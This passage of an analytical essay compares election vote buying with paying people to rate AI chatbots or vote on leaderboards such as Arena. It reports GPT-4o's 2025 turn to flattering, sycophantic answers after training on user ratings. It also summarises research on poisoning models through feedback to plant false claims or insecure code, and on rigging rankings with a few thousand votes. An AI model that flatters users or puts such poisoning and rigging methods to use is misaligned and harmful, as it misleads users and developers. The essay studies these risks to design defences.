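But the coordinator can read every vote, and he could tell a buyer who had complied. Maya is in the same position as a voter in Victoria whose numbered ballot paper an officer had promised not to trace. Election systems often reduce this risk by dividing the decryption key among several people. *Secrecy and Verifiability* gives the example of five trustees, any three of whom can decrypt the votes, so two corrupt trustees could not do it alone. Dividing the coordinator's job is harder, because he has to track each person's key changes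 as well as decrypt a total.

MACI also assumes that Maya controlled her key before the buyer did. If she gives him her first key before replacing it, he can replace it himself and lock her out. She could also create the key inside a sealed chip that never shows it to her and signs only what the buyer's program allows. If the chip can prove that it has held the key from the start, the buyer knows that she has not secretly changed it. The registration booth in the Boston trial would prevent this, because a kiosk makes the credential while the voter has no device of her own. DAOs cannot easily use such a booth, because their members live all over the world and are often anonymous.

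## Paying for feedback on AI systems

Companies that build AI chatbots ask people which answers they prefer, then use the replies to change how the chatbots behave. Public websites collect the same kind of judgment to rank rival chatbots. These ratings, comparisons and comments, together called AI feedback, resemble votes because each person makes a small choice and the total can be worth a lot of money. Election law does not protect AI feedback, just as it does not protect votes in a DAO.

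### From a rater's choice to a changed model

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program trained on a very large amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company behind ChatGPT turns such a program into an assistant. Developers first train it on examples of ideal answers, written by people or by other models. They then give it questions, score its answers, and adjust it so that high-scoring answers become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

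People cannot score every answer, so developers often build a second program, called a reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer. Hired raters read two answers to the same question and pick the better one. The reward model gives each answer a score, and developers fit those scores to the raters' choices. In the usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is e^*a*/(e^*a* + e^*b*), where *a* and *b* are the two scores. If raters choose A three times in four, A's score should be about 1.1 higher than B's. Once fitted, the reward model can score any number of answers that no rater has read, so a rater's choice can affect far more than the two answers she compared.

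*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) mentions two methods of training a chatbot without a reward model. One uses pairs of answers in which raters have marked the better one. The other needs only single answers rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and a company can collect these ratings for free from anyone who uses its chatbot. Many developers repeatedly retrain their models on new batches of such ratings.

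Ranking sites apply the Bradley–Terry formula to whole models. On the best known, Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena, then LMArena), a visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. Arena tells visitors that their votes "directly shape the model rankings". Developers care a good deal about these rankings, though a ranking does not alter any model. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that every major lab uses Arena and that its paid evaluation service brings in money at a rate of $100 million a year.

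### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people and, by OpenAI's account, also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Three days later the company changed the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, and the next day it began restoring the old version.

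The update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users as a new training signal. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. It adds that users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers, which probably made the shift toward flattery larger. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

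Users' opinions also influenced the decision to release the update. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the small number of users who had tried the update seemed to like it, and the company trusted the users over the testers.

This is good evidence that ordinary people's ratings can help change a widely used model, but it does not show how much. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and the same update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and more recent data. The company gave no figure for the weight of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. Nobody is known to have bought any of these ratings, which were apparently sincere. The problem arose because people gave high ratings to answers they liked hearing.

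*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a paper on improving a chatbot already in public use, reports that models trained to predict thumbs-up ratings agreed closely with the developers' main reward model in a small study. The developers still decided against training the chatbot directly on these predictions, because users often skipped the thumbs-up when the chatbot asked a useful clarifying question and gave it to the final answer instead. Users also tended to give it while saying thank you or good night at the end of a conversation, which rewarded flattery. The developers now use the predictions only as an extra score when ranking candidate answers. This would reduce what someone could gain by buying thumbs-up ratings.

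### Paying for work and paying for a verdict

Paying people to rate AI systems is a normal business practice. A developer who pays a rater for each comparison, whichever answer she picks, is buying her time and attention, but someone who pays her only if she picks a particular company's answer is buying her verdict.

American federal law makes it a crime to pay people to vote in an election, as well as to pay them to vote a certain way. A similar ban on paying people to give feedback on AI systems would stop most of the useful work. Reading two long answers on tax law is tedious, and few people would do it carefully without pay.

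A developer tells raters what to look for, such as accuracy or politeness, and may stop hiring those who ignore the instructions, so their pay depends to some extent on their verdicts. But the developer will train its own model on the ratings, so it has reason to want honest ones. The incentive is different if the company pays people to favour its model on a public ranking, because other people rely on those votes as independent opinions and the company gains by misleading them.

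Some payments would be hard to classify as vote buying or not. A company might give free subscriptions to its keenest users and remind them that voting is open on Arena, much as English candidates bought drinks for people who already liked them. The subscriptions would not depend on whether or how the users voted, but the company would still expect to benefit from them.

### Who would want to buy verdicts

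AI developers have the most obvious motive to pay for leaderboard votes. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) points out that rankings influence which model people use, how much publicity a company gets and whether investors fund it. A developer could therefore gain by buying votes for its own model or against a rival's.

A gambler with no connection to any AI company could also profit from a false ranking, because some prediction markets, where people bet on future events, take bets on Arena's ranking. Struct, a site that lists such markets, shows one that paid out if a particular company's model had the highest Arena score at noon on 31 December 2025, so a false ranking would have had to last only until then. That market had 531 traders and a volume of $447,000. Castle, a company that sells protection against automated accounts, describes a similar market for the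 end of 2026.

Castle's closest example is a song that briefly reached first place on Spotify's daily American chart in June 2026. A betting market on whether it would reach first place paid out. Spotify later removed more than 500,000 streams that it considered artificial and moved the song down to fourth. Nobody has publicly proved that the streams were connected to the bets, and Castle has an interest in making such schemes sound common.

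Someone might also pay for ratings to change what a chatbot tells people. A trader might want it to repeat false financial news, and a criminal might want it to write insecure computer code. Hillel and colleagues tested both cases.

Nobody appears to have documented a case of people selling their ratings of AI systems, whether to a developer, a gambler or anyone else. In January 2025 Chatbot Arena said it was "not aware of any attempts" to manipulate its ranking, but that covers only one site and the attempts it noticed. As with postal votes, the lack of known cases is fairly weak evidence that there are none.

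Developers have tried to win better verdicts in other ways. In April 2025 Meta did well in the ranking with a version of Llama 4 that differed from the one it released. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes the site's complaint that Meta should have made clear that this version was customised "to optimize for human preference". Meta had changed the model being judged while leaving voters free to choose as they liked. Under Arena's policy of April 2026, a developer who enters an unreleased model must confirm in writing that it is identical to the version that will be released.

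### How few votes can move a ranking

Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, took 1.7 million past votes from Chatbot Arena and simulated an attacker who added dishonest ones. They assumed that he could recognise his target's answers 95% of the time, in line with the accuracy they had reached in tests on 22 models. He voted only when he thought he had found the target. Since the site picks the two models more or less at random, he had to start many comparisons for each vote he cast:

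| Change in the model's place | Dishonest votes | Comparisons started |
|---|---|---|
| First to second | 557 | 35,000 |
| Second to first | 696 | 45,000 |
| Fifth to first | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

Moving a model one place in the ranking took fewer than 1,000 votes in most cases. Moving the third-ranked model down to fourth took 3,125 because it already had about 77,500 votes, so each new one made little difference.

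An attacker can raise his model's rank without waiting for it to appear in a comparison. The formula fits all the scores together, so his model can move up if he votes against the model just above it when that model is paired with a third. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, simulated this on about the same number of past votes, covering 129 models, and found that a few hundred dishonest votes could raise a model's rank. They count every comparison as a vote, so their figure should be compared with the last column of the table, and it is much smaller.

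Fleisig and colleagues worked with about 100,000 public votes on 55 models. Moving a model up two or three places often took fewer than 2,000 dishonest votes, or 2% of the total. With 10,000, some models rose as many as 20 places. The number required grew roughly in proportion to the total number of votes. Arena's main text ranking now has more than five million votes, 2% of which is more than 100,000. The 2% share agrees fairly well with the result from Huang and colleagues, whose 45,000 comparisons were 2.6% of the votes they used.

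The top places can also depend on very few votes. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* describes work by researchers at MIT and IBM, who found that removing two of the most influential votes from a set of 57,477 changed which model came first. A buyer could not do this, because he cannot delete other people's votes and would not know in advance which ones mattered. But the result does show that the two leading models were almost tied. A buyer gets the most for his money in a close race, as agents at English polls knew when they raised their offers in the last hour. A ranking that relied on expert raters and 80 carefully written questions was much more stable, since changing its leader required removing 92 of 3,355 judgments.

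All these figures come from calculations on old data. None of the research teams tried to change a live ranking, and the simulations by Huang and colleagues and by Min and colleagues used votes from 2025 or earlier.

### Paying for questions

Fleisig and colleagues also found a way to raise a model's rank without dishonest votes. Because models differ in what they do well and the ranking counts every comparison equally, adding comparisons in a model's strongest areas can move it up. In their data, one model rose from 33rd place to 18th after they added comparisons in Hungarian, its best language. As few as 500 extra comparisons in a well-chosen language could change a model's place.

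A developer could do something similar to turnout buying by paying Hungarian speakers to ask questions in Hungarian and vote as they thought right. He would not need to check their votes, because on average they would help him. The votes would be honest, so a search for dishonest voters would find nothing. Fleisig and colleagues suggest grouping the questions, for example by language, and giving each group a fixed weight. That would work against a developer who exploited an obvious grouping like language, but he could choose a less obvious one.

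### What hidden model names prevent

Arena shows the models' names only after the visitor has voted, and it discards votes if an answer gives a name away. The secret ballot hides a person's choice from the buyer, whereas Arena hides from the seller which product her vote will favour. She may therefore be unable to vote as she promised, even if she means to.

The models' names appear after the vote, however, so the seller can photograph the screen and send the picture to the buyer. The picture proves how she cast that vote but not the others, so it is poor evidence of how she votes overall if she cannot tell the models apart. Suppose a buyer offers $1 for every picture in which his model wins. The seller can vote at random, send him the wins and delete the losses. About half of her votes on his model will be losses, which cancel out the wins he pays for.

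Hiding which model wrote each answer prevents vote buying only to the extent that the seller can't recognise the buyer's model. If she can recognise it 95% of the time, 19 of every 20 of her votes go the way he wants, and pictures of her votes become worth paying for. Huang and colleagues reached that accuracy with simple methods. Companies can identify their own models even more reliably, because they can keep a record of what those models write.

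Hiding the names also guards against bias in honest raters. A hired rater who knows which company is paying her might lean towards its answers without anyone asking her to.

### The operators' defences

Huang and colleagues told Chatbot Arena about the problem in August 2024, and Min and colleagues did in September. The site already blocked automated visitors, limited how often people could vote and looked for suspicious voting patterns. It then began adding logins and tests that are hard for a program to pass.

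Huang and colleagues estimated how much such measures would raise an attacker's costs. Without them, an attack would cost about $440, mostly for learning to recognise the target model. If the site ignored previously asked questions, each comparison would cost about $2.20, so the 45,000 comparisons that took the second model to first place would cost roughly $99,000. A large AI company could afford that, but most gamblers could not, at least in a market with a total volume of $447,000.

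The site can also compare a person's votes with those of ordinary visitors. An attacker can avoid suspicion by following the public ranking whenever his target is absent, so Huang and colleagues suggest publishing a slightly altered ranking. Anyone who copied it would repeat its errors and give himself away. But the more the operator altered the ranking to catch cheats, the less accurate and useful it would be to everyone else.

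These defences mainly stop one person from pretending to be many. A vote buyer would pay real people, each with a genuine account and perhaps a few dozen votes. Huang and colleagues admit that they could hardly stop a rich attacker, who "could hire many users to submit legitimate votes". Election officials have the same problem, because identity checks stop impostors but not genuine voters who have taken money.

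If each person did 100 comparisons, the buyer would still need 2,060 people to move the fifth model to first place in the simulation. With that many people involved, the scheme would be unlikely to stay secret for long.

### How few ratings can move a model

A company's private feedback is a different target because outsiders cannot see the total or how much weight the company gives it. Hillel and colleagues tested whether one user could plant a false claim in a model using only questions and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. They trained a small research model on 2,000 examples, 200 of them malicious. After training, the model repeated invented facts, fake financial news or insecure code, and did about as well as before on a general knowledge test.

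To find the most that such training could achieve, the researchers also put false examples directly into the data. The model then chose the falsehood in 97% of multiple-choice questions. An ordinary user can only rate answers the model writes, so 97% is an upper limit on what she could achieve.

The experiment shows a weakness in the training method, but the danger to a commercial chatbot is hard to judge because it depends on details that companies seldom publish. One in ten of the ratings in the experiment was malicious, which would mean 100,000 bad ratings in a set of a million. But Hillel and colleagues cite research suggesting that the number of malicious examples matters more than their share. Companies may also filter ratings before using them.

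Buying thumbs-up ratings would be odd. If 200 ratings are enough to change a chatbot's answers, one person could submit them all without paying anyone. If the company checks for this, the buyer would need many accounts, and he could not see whether the company had used any of the ratings. He could still ask the chatbot later whether his claim was true and pay only if it repeated the claim, much as a Roman candidate could promise a whole tribe money that depended on the result.

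### Paid reviews

The closest existing market is for product reviews. Amazon sellers set up private Facebook groups, where they offer people a full refund, and sometimes a little extra, for buying a product and leaving a five-star review. The customer pays first, and the seller refunds her only after the review appears on the product page, where anyone can read it. In the bribery model *q* is 1, as it was in England before 1872, so the seller bears almost no risk that she will take the money and write what she thinks.

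He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, in *Exploiting Social Media for Fake Reviews*, collected the offers from these groups by hand, then tracked the products' ratings, sales rank, advertising and prices on Amazon. Sellers bought reviews for many kinds of products, including some that already had many reviews and high ratings. Buying reviews was associated with a significant but short-lived rise in a product's average rating and number of reviews.

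The effect on sales was harder to measure, because a seller who buys reviews may also be advertising more. Amazon sharply changed its policy for a short time, and since the sellers had not chosen the change, the researchers could use it to separate the effect of the ratings from everything else the sellers were doing. *The Market for Fake Reviews* reports that manipulating ratings had a large effect on sales.

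Automatic filters catch some of these fake reviews. The three researchers say in an account published by the American Association for Physician Leadership that the review site Yelp filters out about 16% of its reviews, and that sellers have become better at writing fakes that get through.

The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, issued a rule against fake reviews in August 2024. It forbids businesses to offer money or other rewards on condition that a review is positive or negative, but they may still reward people for writing reviews if the reviewers are free to say what they like. Courts can impose penalties of more than $50,000 for each knowing violation. For a $20 product, even a one-in-a-thousand chance of such a penalty adds more than $50 to the expected cost of each five-star review a seller buys. That should deter sellers who have a business in the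 United States and something to lose, but it will do much less to deter sellers abroad whom American courts cannot easily reach.

The Commission wrote the rule for reviews that a website publishes. The rule seems not to cover a thumbs-up, which goes privately to the company that made the chatbot. Votes on Arena are a less clear case, because the site publishes a ranking calculated from the votes, and voters do not know which product they are judging when they vote. A developer who paid for such votes might still be breaking the older and broader law against deceiving consumers.

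## Could feedback on AI systems be made secret from payers?

A seller on Amazon can read a review before paying for it, but only the company that runs a chatbot sees the thumbs-up ratings of its answers. Anyone else who pays for a rating needs the rater to prove what she did. Nobody appears to have proposed or built a feedback system designed to prevent such proof. Researchers have solved parts of the problem for other reasons, mostly to protect raters' privacy.

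### Research on private and dishonest ratings

Ratings can reveal a good deal about a person. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, give the example of investment advisers who rate an AI system's recommendations and so disclose their own strategies. (Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is the usual name for training a model on people's ratings.)

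The standard protection is differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change what an observer sees. A training method protects ratings in this way if changing any one rating makes each possible result at most e^ε times as likely. The designer chooses ε (epsilon), and a smaller value gives stronger protection. At ε = 0.1, no result becomes more than about 11% likelier, so an observer learns very little about that rating.

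The simplest method is randomised response, which Warner devised in 1965 for surveys on sensitive subjects. When a rater chooses between two answers, software passes on her real choice with probability *q* = e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and reverses it the rest of the time. *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025) applies this rule to AI feedback. Nobody who sees a single report can be sure what the rater chose, but the operator collecting the ratings knows *q* and can correct the total for the reversals.

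Apple runs the closest thing to a working system, which it uses to improve its AI features. The phones of people who have opted in compare artificial emails with real ones stored on the device, then send a signal showing which artificial email is closest. The signal is noisy, and Apple learns only which artificial emails are most often the closest match. Apple's *Differential Privacy Overview* describes a related method that reverses each value with probability 1/(1 + e^(ε/2)). But the phone's owner does not choose the signal, so it contains no judgment of hers that a payer could buy.

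This protection can make the trained model less accurate. In *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data*, Qi, Wang and Wang (2026) trained language models to predict answers to the World Values Survey, using 94 questions reworded 20 times each. Randomised response made smaller errors than two more elaborate methods at most settings, but its errors matched those of unprotected training only when ε reached about 10. They calculated that at ε = 9 the software would change fewer than one of the 1,500 training answers. A payer who could read those answers would therefore know nearly all of the originals, so a setting that preserved accuracy would give no protection against bribery.

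*Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026) reports results comparable to ordinary training under a strict privacy limit. The limit covers one rating at a time, but the paper leaves protecting all of a person's ratings to future work. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, apply such a limit only while fitting the reward model. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025), in *PluralLLM*, leave ratings with the groups that gave them, and the groups jointly train a program that predicts preferences.

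In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) assume that each rater wants the finished model to suit her own tastes and may misreport her preferences to get it. Their analysis includes no outside payer, but a bribed rater has much the same reason to lie. They found that a single dishonest rater could make the result of one existing method almost arbitrarily bad. They also proved that any method under which raters never gain by lying can, in the worst case, produce a model *k* times worse than the best possible one, where *k* is the number of raters. The proof uses a theorem from voting theory, which implies that such a method must either obey one fixed rater or choose between two fixed options.

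Their compromise is to estimate each rater's preferences separately and take the median. If five raters score some quality 2, 3, 3, 4 and 4, the average is 3.2 and the median is 3. A bribed rater who changes her 4 to 100 raises the average to 22.4 but leaves the median at 3. Given enough data, the method makes lying nearly pointless, but the operator has to know which ratings came from the same person.

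Pooling ratings without regard to who gave them does not solve the problem either. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) shows that ordinary RLHF, which does this, still responds to how strongly people report their preferences. A rater who would sincerely pick one answer six times in ten can gain influence by picking it every time.

The nearest theory of bribery is in *B-Privacy*, which covers votes in DAOs, not AI feedback. It defines a "bribe margin" as how much complying raises a voter's chance of being paid. The bribe must be at least the voter's expected loss from complying, divided by this margin. In the simple bribery model the margin is *q* − (1 − *q*), or 2*q* − 1, so both formulas give the same minimum bribe.

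Adding random noise to published totals shrinks the margin. In calculations on past DAO votes where at least five voters would have had to switch sides to change the result, noise made bribery about four times as expensive on average. It helped much less where a few members held most of the voting power. Even if a system announces only the winner, a payer can still promise voters money if his side wins.

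### What a secret rating would need

No developer has tested these ideas together as a defence against bribery. The rest of the argument is an inference from elections and privacy research, and its prices are invented.

Raters should have no record of their ratings that they can show to a payer. Arena would have to stop revealing the models' names after each vote, which would disappoint visitors who vote partly to learn them. A chatbot would have to show the same screen after a thumbs up as after a thumbs down, and leave users' ratings out of any data they could download.

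A rater should also be able to change her rating without anyone else noticing. Then a picture of the rating shows only what she had chosen when it was taken. The change must leave no trace that a payer could ask to see, such as a confirmation email. MACI, a voting system designed to resist bribery, similarly lets a voter replace her key with a message that looks like any other.

Finally, operators should publish only pooled results. LMArena, as Arena was then called, said that it shared part of its voting data with researchers, including the questions, the outcomes and the pairs of models. A payer could tell a seller to put an odd phrase in her question, then look for it in the released data. This is pattern voting with many more possible patterns. However, LMArena (2025) said in its policy that publishing a fraction of the data lets anyone audit the ranking, which is a good reason for the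 release.

As a compromise, the site could show individual votes only to a few auditors who had promised secrecy, and publish totals for groups too large to expose one person. It would also have to update those totals at long intervals, because a payer who compared two totals a minute apart might see a single vote arrive, much as agents at English polls followed the running count.

Separating ratings from raters can also make an AI system less accurate. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) compares training with and without raters' identities on four simulated control tasks. Without identities, the system was 6 to 10 percentage points less accurate at predicting what individual users wanted on three tasks, and did as well on the fourth. It still did better than the two older methods on average.

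### What random reversals would cost a payer

Suppose a rater would need $10 to call the worse of two answers the better one. Software then applies randomised response, and the payer sees only the report. Because the report is right with probability *q*, the smallest bribe that works is 10/(2*q* − 1) dollars, as in the simple bribery model:

| ε | Chance that the report is true (*q*) | Smallest bribe | Payer's expected payment | Raters needed for the same precision |
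|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reversals | 1 | $10 | $10 | 1 times |
| 1 | 0.731 | $21.6 | $15.8 | 4.7 times |
| 0.5 | 0.622 | $40.8 | $25.4 | 16.7 times |
| 0.1 | 0.525 | $200 | $105 | 400 times |

The last column applies when raters split evenly between the two answers. The operator needs more raters because random reversals pull every result towards 50%. At ε = 1, if 60% of raters prefer answer A, only about 54.6% of reports favour it. The operator can estimate the true share by subtracting 0.269, the chance of a reversal, and dividing by 0.462, which is 2*q* − 1. But the division magnifies random error by a factor of about 2.2. Since precision improves with the square root of the number of raters, the operator needs about 4.7 times as many.

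The extra raters also make the payer's task harder. To move the average by the same amount at ε = 1, he must buy 4.7 times as many verdicts, and each costs him more. His expected bill rises about 7-fold at ε = 1, 42-fold at ε = 0.5 and 4,200-fold at ε = 0.1. An operator who pays raters would also face a large bill, and at ε = 0.1 it would be 400 times the usual wages, which is too expensive for most purposes.

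Collecting the true ratings and adding noise once, to the total, requires far fewer raters than randomised response. With 100,000 raters and ε = 0.1, about 800 extra raters would restore the lost precision, whereas randomised response would need 40 million in all. If the payer sees only the noisy total, he still has to offer at least $200, because the privacy limit caps how much one rating can change the chance of any result he might pay for. But somebody must see the true ratings, which puts that person in the same position as MACI's coordinator.

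Raters usually give many ratings, which weakens the protection because the random reversals tend to cancel out over many reports. Suppose that, without payment, a rater would vote against the payer's product every time, that she would need 10 cents to make up for each false rating, and that ε is 0.1. A payer who judged her reports one by one would have to offer $2 for each favourable report, or $200 for a hundred. If he knows which hundred reports are hers, he can instead offer a single payment of about $27 if at least 51 of them favour his product.

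Dividing ε among all of a rater's ratings would fix this, but Zhang and colleagues show that the operator's estimate then gets worse as each person rates more. If ε = 1 covers a hundred ratings from each person, the operator needs about 85 times as many people as it would if each gave only one rating. Their method instead combines each person's ratings during training and adds noise at that stage, so extra ratings help. The company still sees the true ratings.

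The $10 in the example is probably far too high for most AI feedback. Voters may care a good deal about who governs them, but few people care which chatbot wins a comparison. Secrecy multiplies the bribe a payer must offer, which helps little if the rater would otherwise accept almost nothing. If a rater values giving her real verdict at only 5 cents, a bribe of $1 works even at ε = 0.1, and someone who doesn't care at all will take a penny. The Spectator made the same point in 1875 about electors with no convictions.

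### Recordings, comments and fake accounts

A rater can film her screen. The film shows her choice before the software can reverse it, so it brings *q* back to 1 and the price back to $10, however small ε is.

The best defence against a payer who demands proof of a rating is to let the rater change it afterwards. The payer could then ask her to film her choice just before ratings close, or demand her password. But AI feedback has no polling day, so the operator could close each batch at a random, unannounced time. *Electt* (2020) instead describes an online voting system that counts only the first vote, so a voter can cast her own choice first and then appear to obey by voting again. That fails if the coercer reaches her before she has voted, and *Electt* concedes that no remote system can stop someone from taking over another person's vote.

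Hired raters could work in a supervised room without phones, as Italians vote, but ordinary users could not. Even where raters can change a rating later, they have to care enough to do it. Someone who values undoing a paid rating at only 5 cents will probably leave it as it is.

Comments are harder to protect than ratings, because people can be recognised by their spelling or by a phrase agreed with the payer. An operator could keep comments separate from ratings, let only auditors read them, or have a program reword them before anyone sees them. Each of these measures makes comments less useful. Comments can explain what was wrong with an answer, and rewording may remove details that a developer needs.

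Secrecy does not stop a person who runs a thousand accounts himself, because he doesn't rely on sellers to vote as he paid them to. It also does not stop a company from raising its model's rank by entering copies of other models, a tactic that worked in simulations by Fleisig and colleagues.

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* proposes remedies including voter authentication and rate limits. These are compatible with secrecy if the operator separates checking identity from collecting ratings, as polling stations do. One office could check that the rater is a real person and give her an untraceable token, and another could accept one rating for each token. But visitors who can now vote with little trouble would have to prove who they are.

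Randomised response makes fake accounts more dangerous, as Cheu, Smith and Ullman (2019) explain in *Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy*. The operator has to scale up the weak signal in the reports, by a factor of about 20 at ε = 0.1. An account that skips the random step and always reports the payer's choice therefore counts about 20 times as much as a bribed rater who lies to working software, so a hundred such accounts could have the same effect as 2,000 bribed raters. The payer could also pay a real person to install altered software, which would give the payer both proof and extra influence.

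Cheu and colleagues proved that randomised response shares this weakness with every scheme of this kind in which each device adds its own noise and the operator does not query it further. They suggest checking that devices run unaltered software, or using cryptography so that several computers can produce a noisy total without any of them seeing the individual answers. The second also avoids relying on one trusted person, so it seems better suited to AI feedback.

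### Paying for the finished model

A payer who can't see ratings can still question the released chatbot and pay raters based on its answers. Suppose a trader promises 1,000 raters $50 each if the next version recommends his fund. If one rater's efforts raise the chance of that by a tenth of a percentage point, they raise her expected payment by 5 cents. Differential privacy can limit her influence. If the limit covers all her ratings together and ε is 0.1, they can change the chance of any result by at most 5 percentage points, which would raise her expected payment by at most $2.50.

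That guarantee weakens each rater's incentive, but it does not protect the model if all 1,000 raters do as the trader asks. Raters who have no opinion of the fund may well do so, since they lose almost nothing by obeying.

The number of raters a payer needs depends on his aim. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, corrupted growing shares of the ratings used to train reward models. One-sixth to one-third of the ratings had to be wrong before the signal that training relies on fell by half. A payer who wanted to make a model worse overall would therefore have to buy many ratings. Planting one false claim may take far fewer, as Hillel and colleagues found in an experiment with a small model.

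Wu also found that the usual measure of a reward model's accuracy hardly changed while the ratings were getting worse, so a developer who watched only that measure might miss a large bribery campaign. Developers would do better to test new versions directly for unexpected changes, such as a sudden bias toward one fund. They can do this without knowing who rated what.

### When the developer pays

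Elections keep the ballot secret from both candidates and officials, but AI developers have a reason to look at individual ratings, because some raters are careless. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent raters from existing data and found that the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

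Adding noise to ratings to hide a rater's verdict from a payer also makes it harder for her employer to tell whether she is careless. Suppose a careful rater gets 90% of test questions right, while a careless one guesses and gets half. With true ratings, about nine questions each are enough to make the gap between their scores twice as large as its typical random error. If software applies randomised response at ε = 0.1, the careful rater appears to get only 52% right, so the same check takes about 5,000 questions each.

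The developer may also be the one offering bribes, chiefly for votes on a public ranking. The ranking's operator could keep those votes secret from the developer. However, Arena sells evaluations to the companies whose models it ranks, and these companies have the strongest motive to buy votes. This is not evidence that Arena has shown them anyone's votes, but raters have to trust that it hasn't.

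*Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) argues that the organisations that train models should be separate from those that evaluate them. With this separation, an independent auditor could check raters under pseudonyms and tell the developer whom to stop hiring, while the developer received only noisy totals. The auditor would then become a target for bribes. Dividing the key to the raters' records among several auditors, as some election systems divide a key among trustees, would at least force a payer to corrupt more than one.

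Raters are unlikely to notice if a dishonest operator changes their choices. When Wu secretly swapped people's stated preferences between two texts, they failed to notice 91% of the swaps. Asking raters to confirm their past choices would therefore catch little tampering, and the list of choices would give them proof to show a payer.

Someone with enough money can bypass the raters and pay the developer to change the chatbot's answers. Secret feedback does not prevent this, just as the secret ballot did not stop money from moving to pressure groups after 1883. The best reply is that paying raters and paying the developer suit different payers. A developer with a reputation to protect may refuse the money or insist on labelling the result as advertising, and a criminal who wants a chatbot to write insecure code would be unlikely to approach the developer. Raters would still be his easiest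 target, unless he could do the rating himself.

### Adding a ban

Ascencio and Chang point to extensive research showing that the secret ballot has failed to curb vote buying. Secret ratings of AI systems would probably offer weaker protection than a secret ballot, since people can film themselves rating at home and many don't care about the outcome. A ban on buying ratings is therefore more useful than a ban on buying votes in a well-run election.

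The ban would have to let developers keep paying people for their time and care, while forbidding anyone from offering a reward that depended on which answer or model the rater preferred. The American rule against fake reviews already makes this distinction for businesses that buy reviews. A similar rule could cover training feedback and votes on rankings, and apply to offers as well as payments. It would still not cover a company that gave its fans free subscriptions without asking for anything, a gap like the one critics saw in the 1809 ban on selling Commons seats.

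Partial secrecy can reduce the fine needed to deter a payer. Suppose a verdict is worth $1 to the payer and the rater needs 10 cents to give it. Without secrecy, the payer gains 90 cents from each purchase. If one purchase in a thousand leads to a conviction, the fine must exceed $900 to deter him. If verdicts are randomly reversed at ε = 0.5, he expects to pay about 25 cents, so a fine of about $750 is enough. At ε = 0.1, he expects to pay more than the verdict is worth, so he has no reason to buy it even if doing so is legal.

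Secrecy may help a ban more by increasing the number of possible witnesses. In the earlier example, a buyer needed 2,060 people to move a model from fifth place to first. If each of them had a one-in-a-thousand chance of reporting him, he would have about a 13% chance of not being reported. If random reversals at ε = 0.5 led the operator to collect 16.7 times as many votes, he would need about 34,000 people, and somebody would almost certainly report him. Judge Blair's experience in Adams County suggests that lenient treatment for sellers who came forward would make a report even more likely.

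A ban would also cover payments that secrecy can't prevent, such as payment for a rating the rater has filmed or payment that depends on how the finished model behaves. It would not cover a person who used fake accounts, because he pays nobody for a rating, so a law would have to forbid fake accounts separately. Raters and payers may also live in different countries, and a court in the rater's country may have no power over the payer.

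Lawmakers could require disclosure of any direct payment to a developer meant to change what its chatbot recommends. British candidates had to declare their spending after 1883, and some faked the accounts. A developer's books would be easier to falsify than its chatbot's behaviour, so investigators would need to compare the two.
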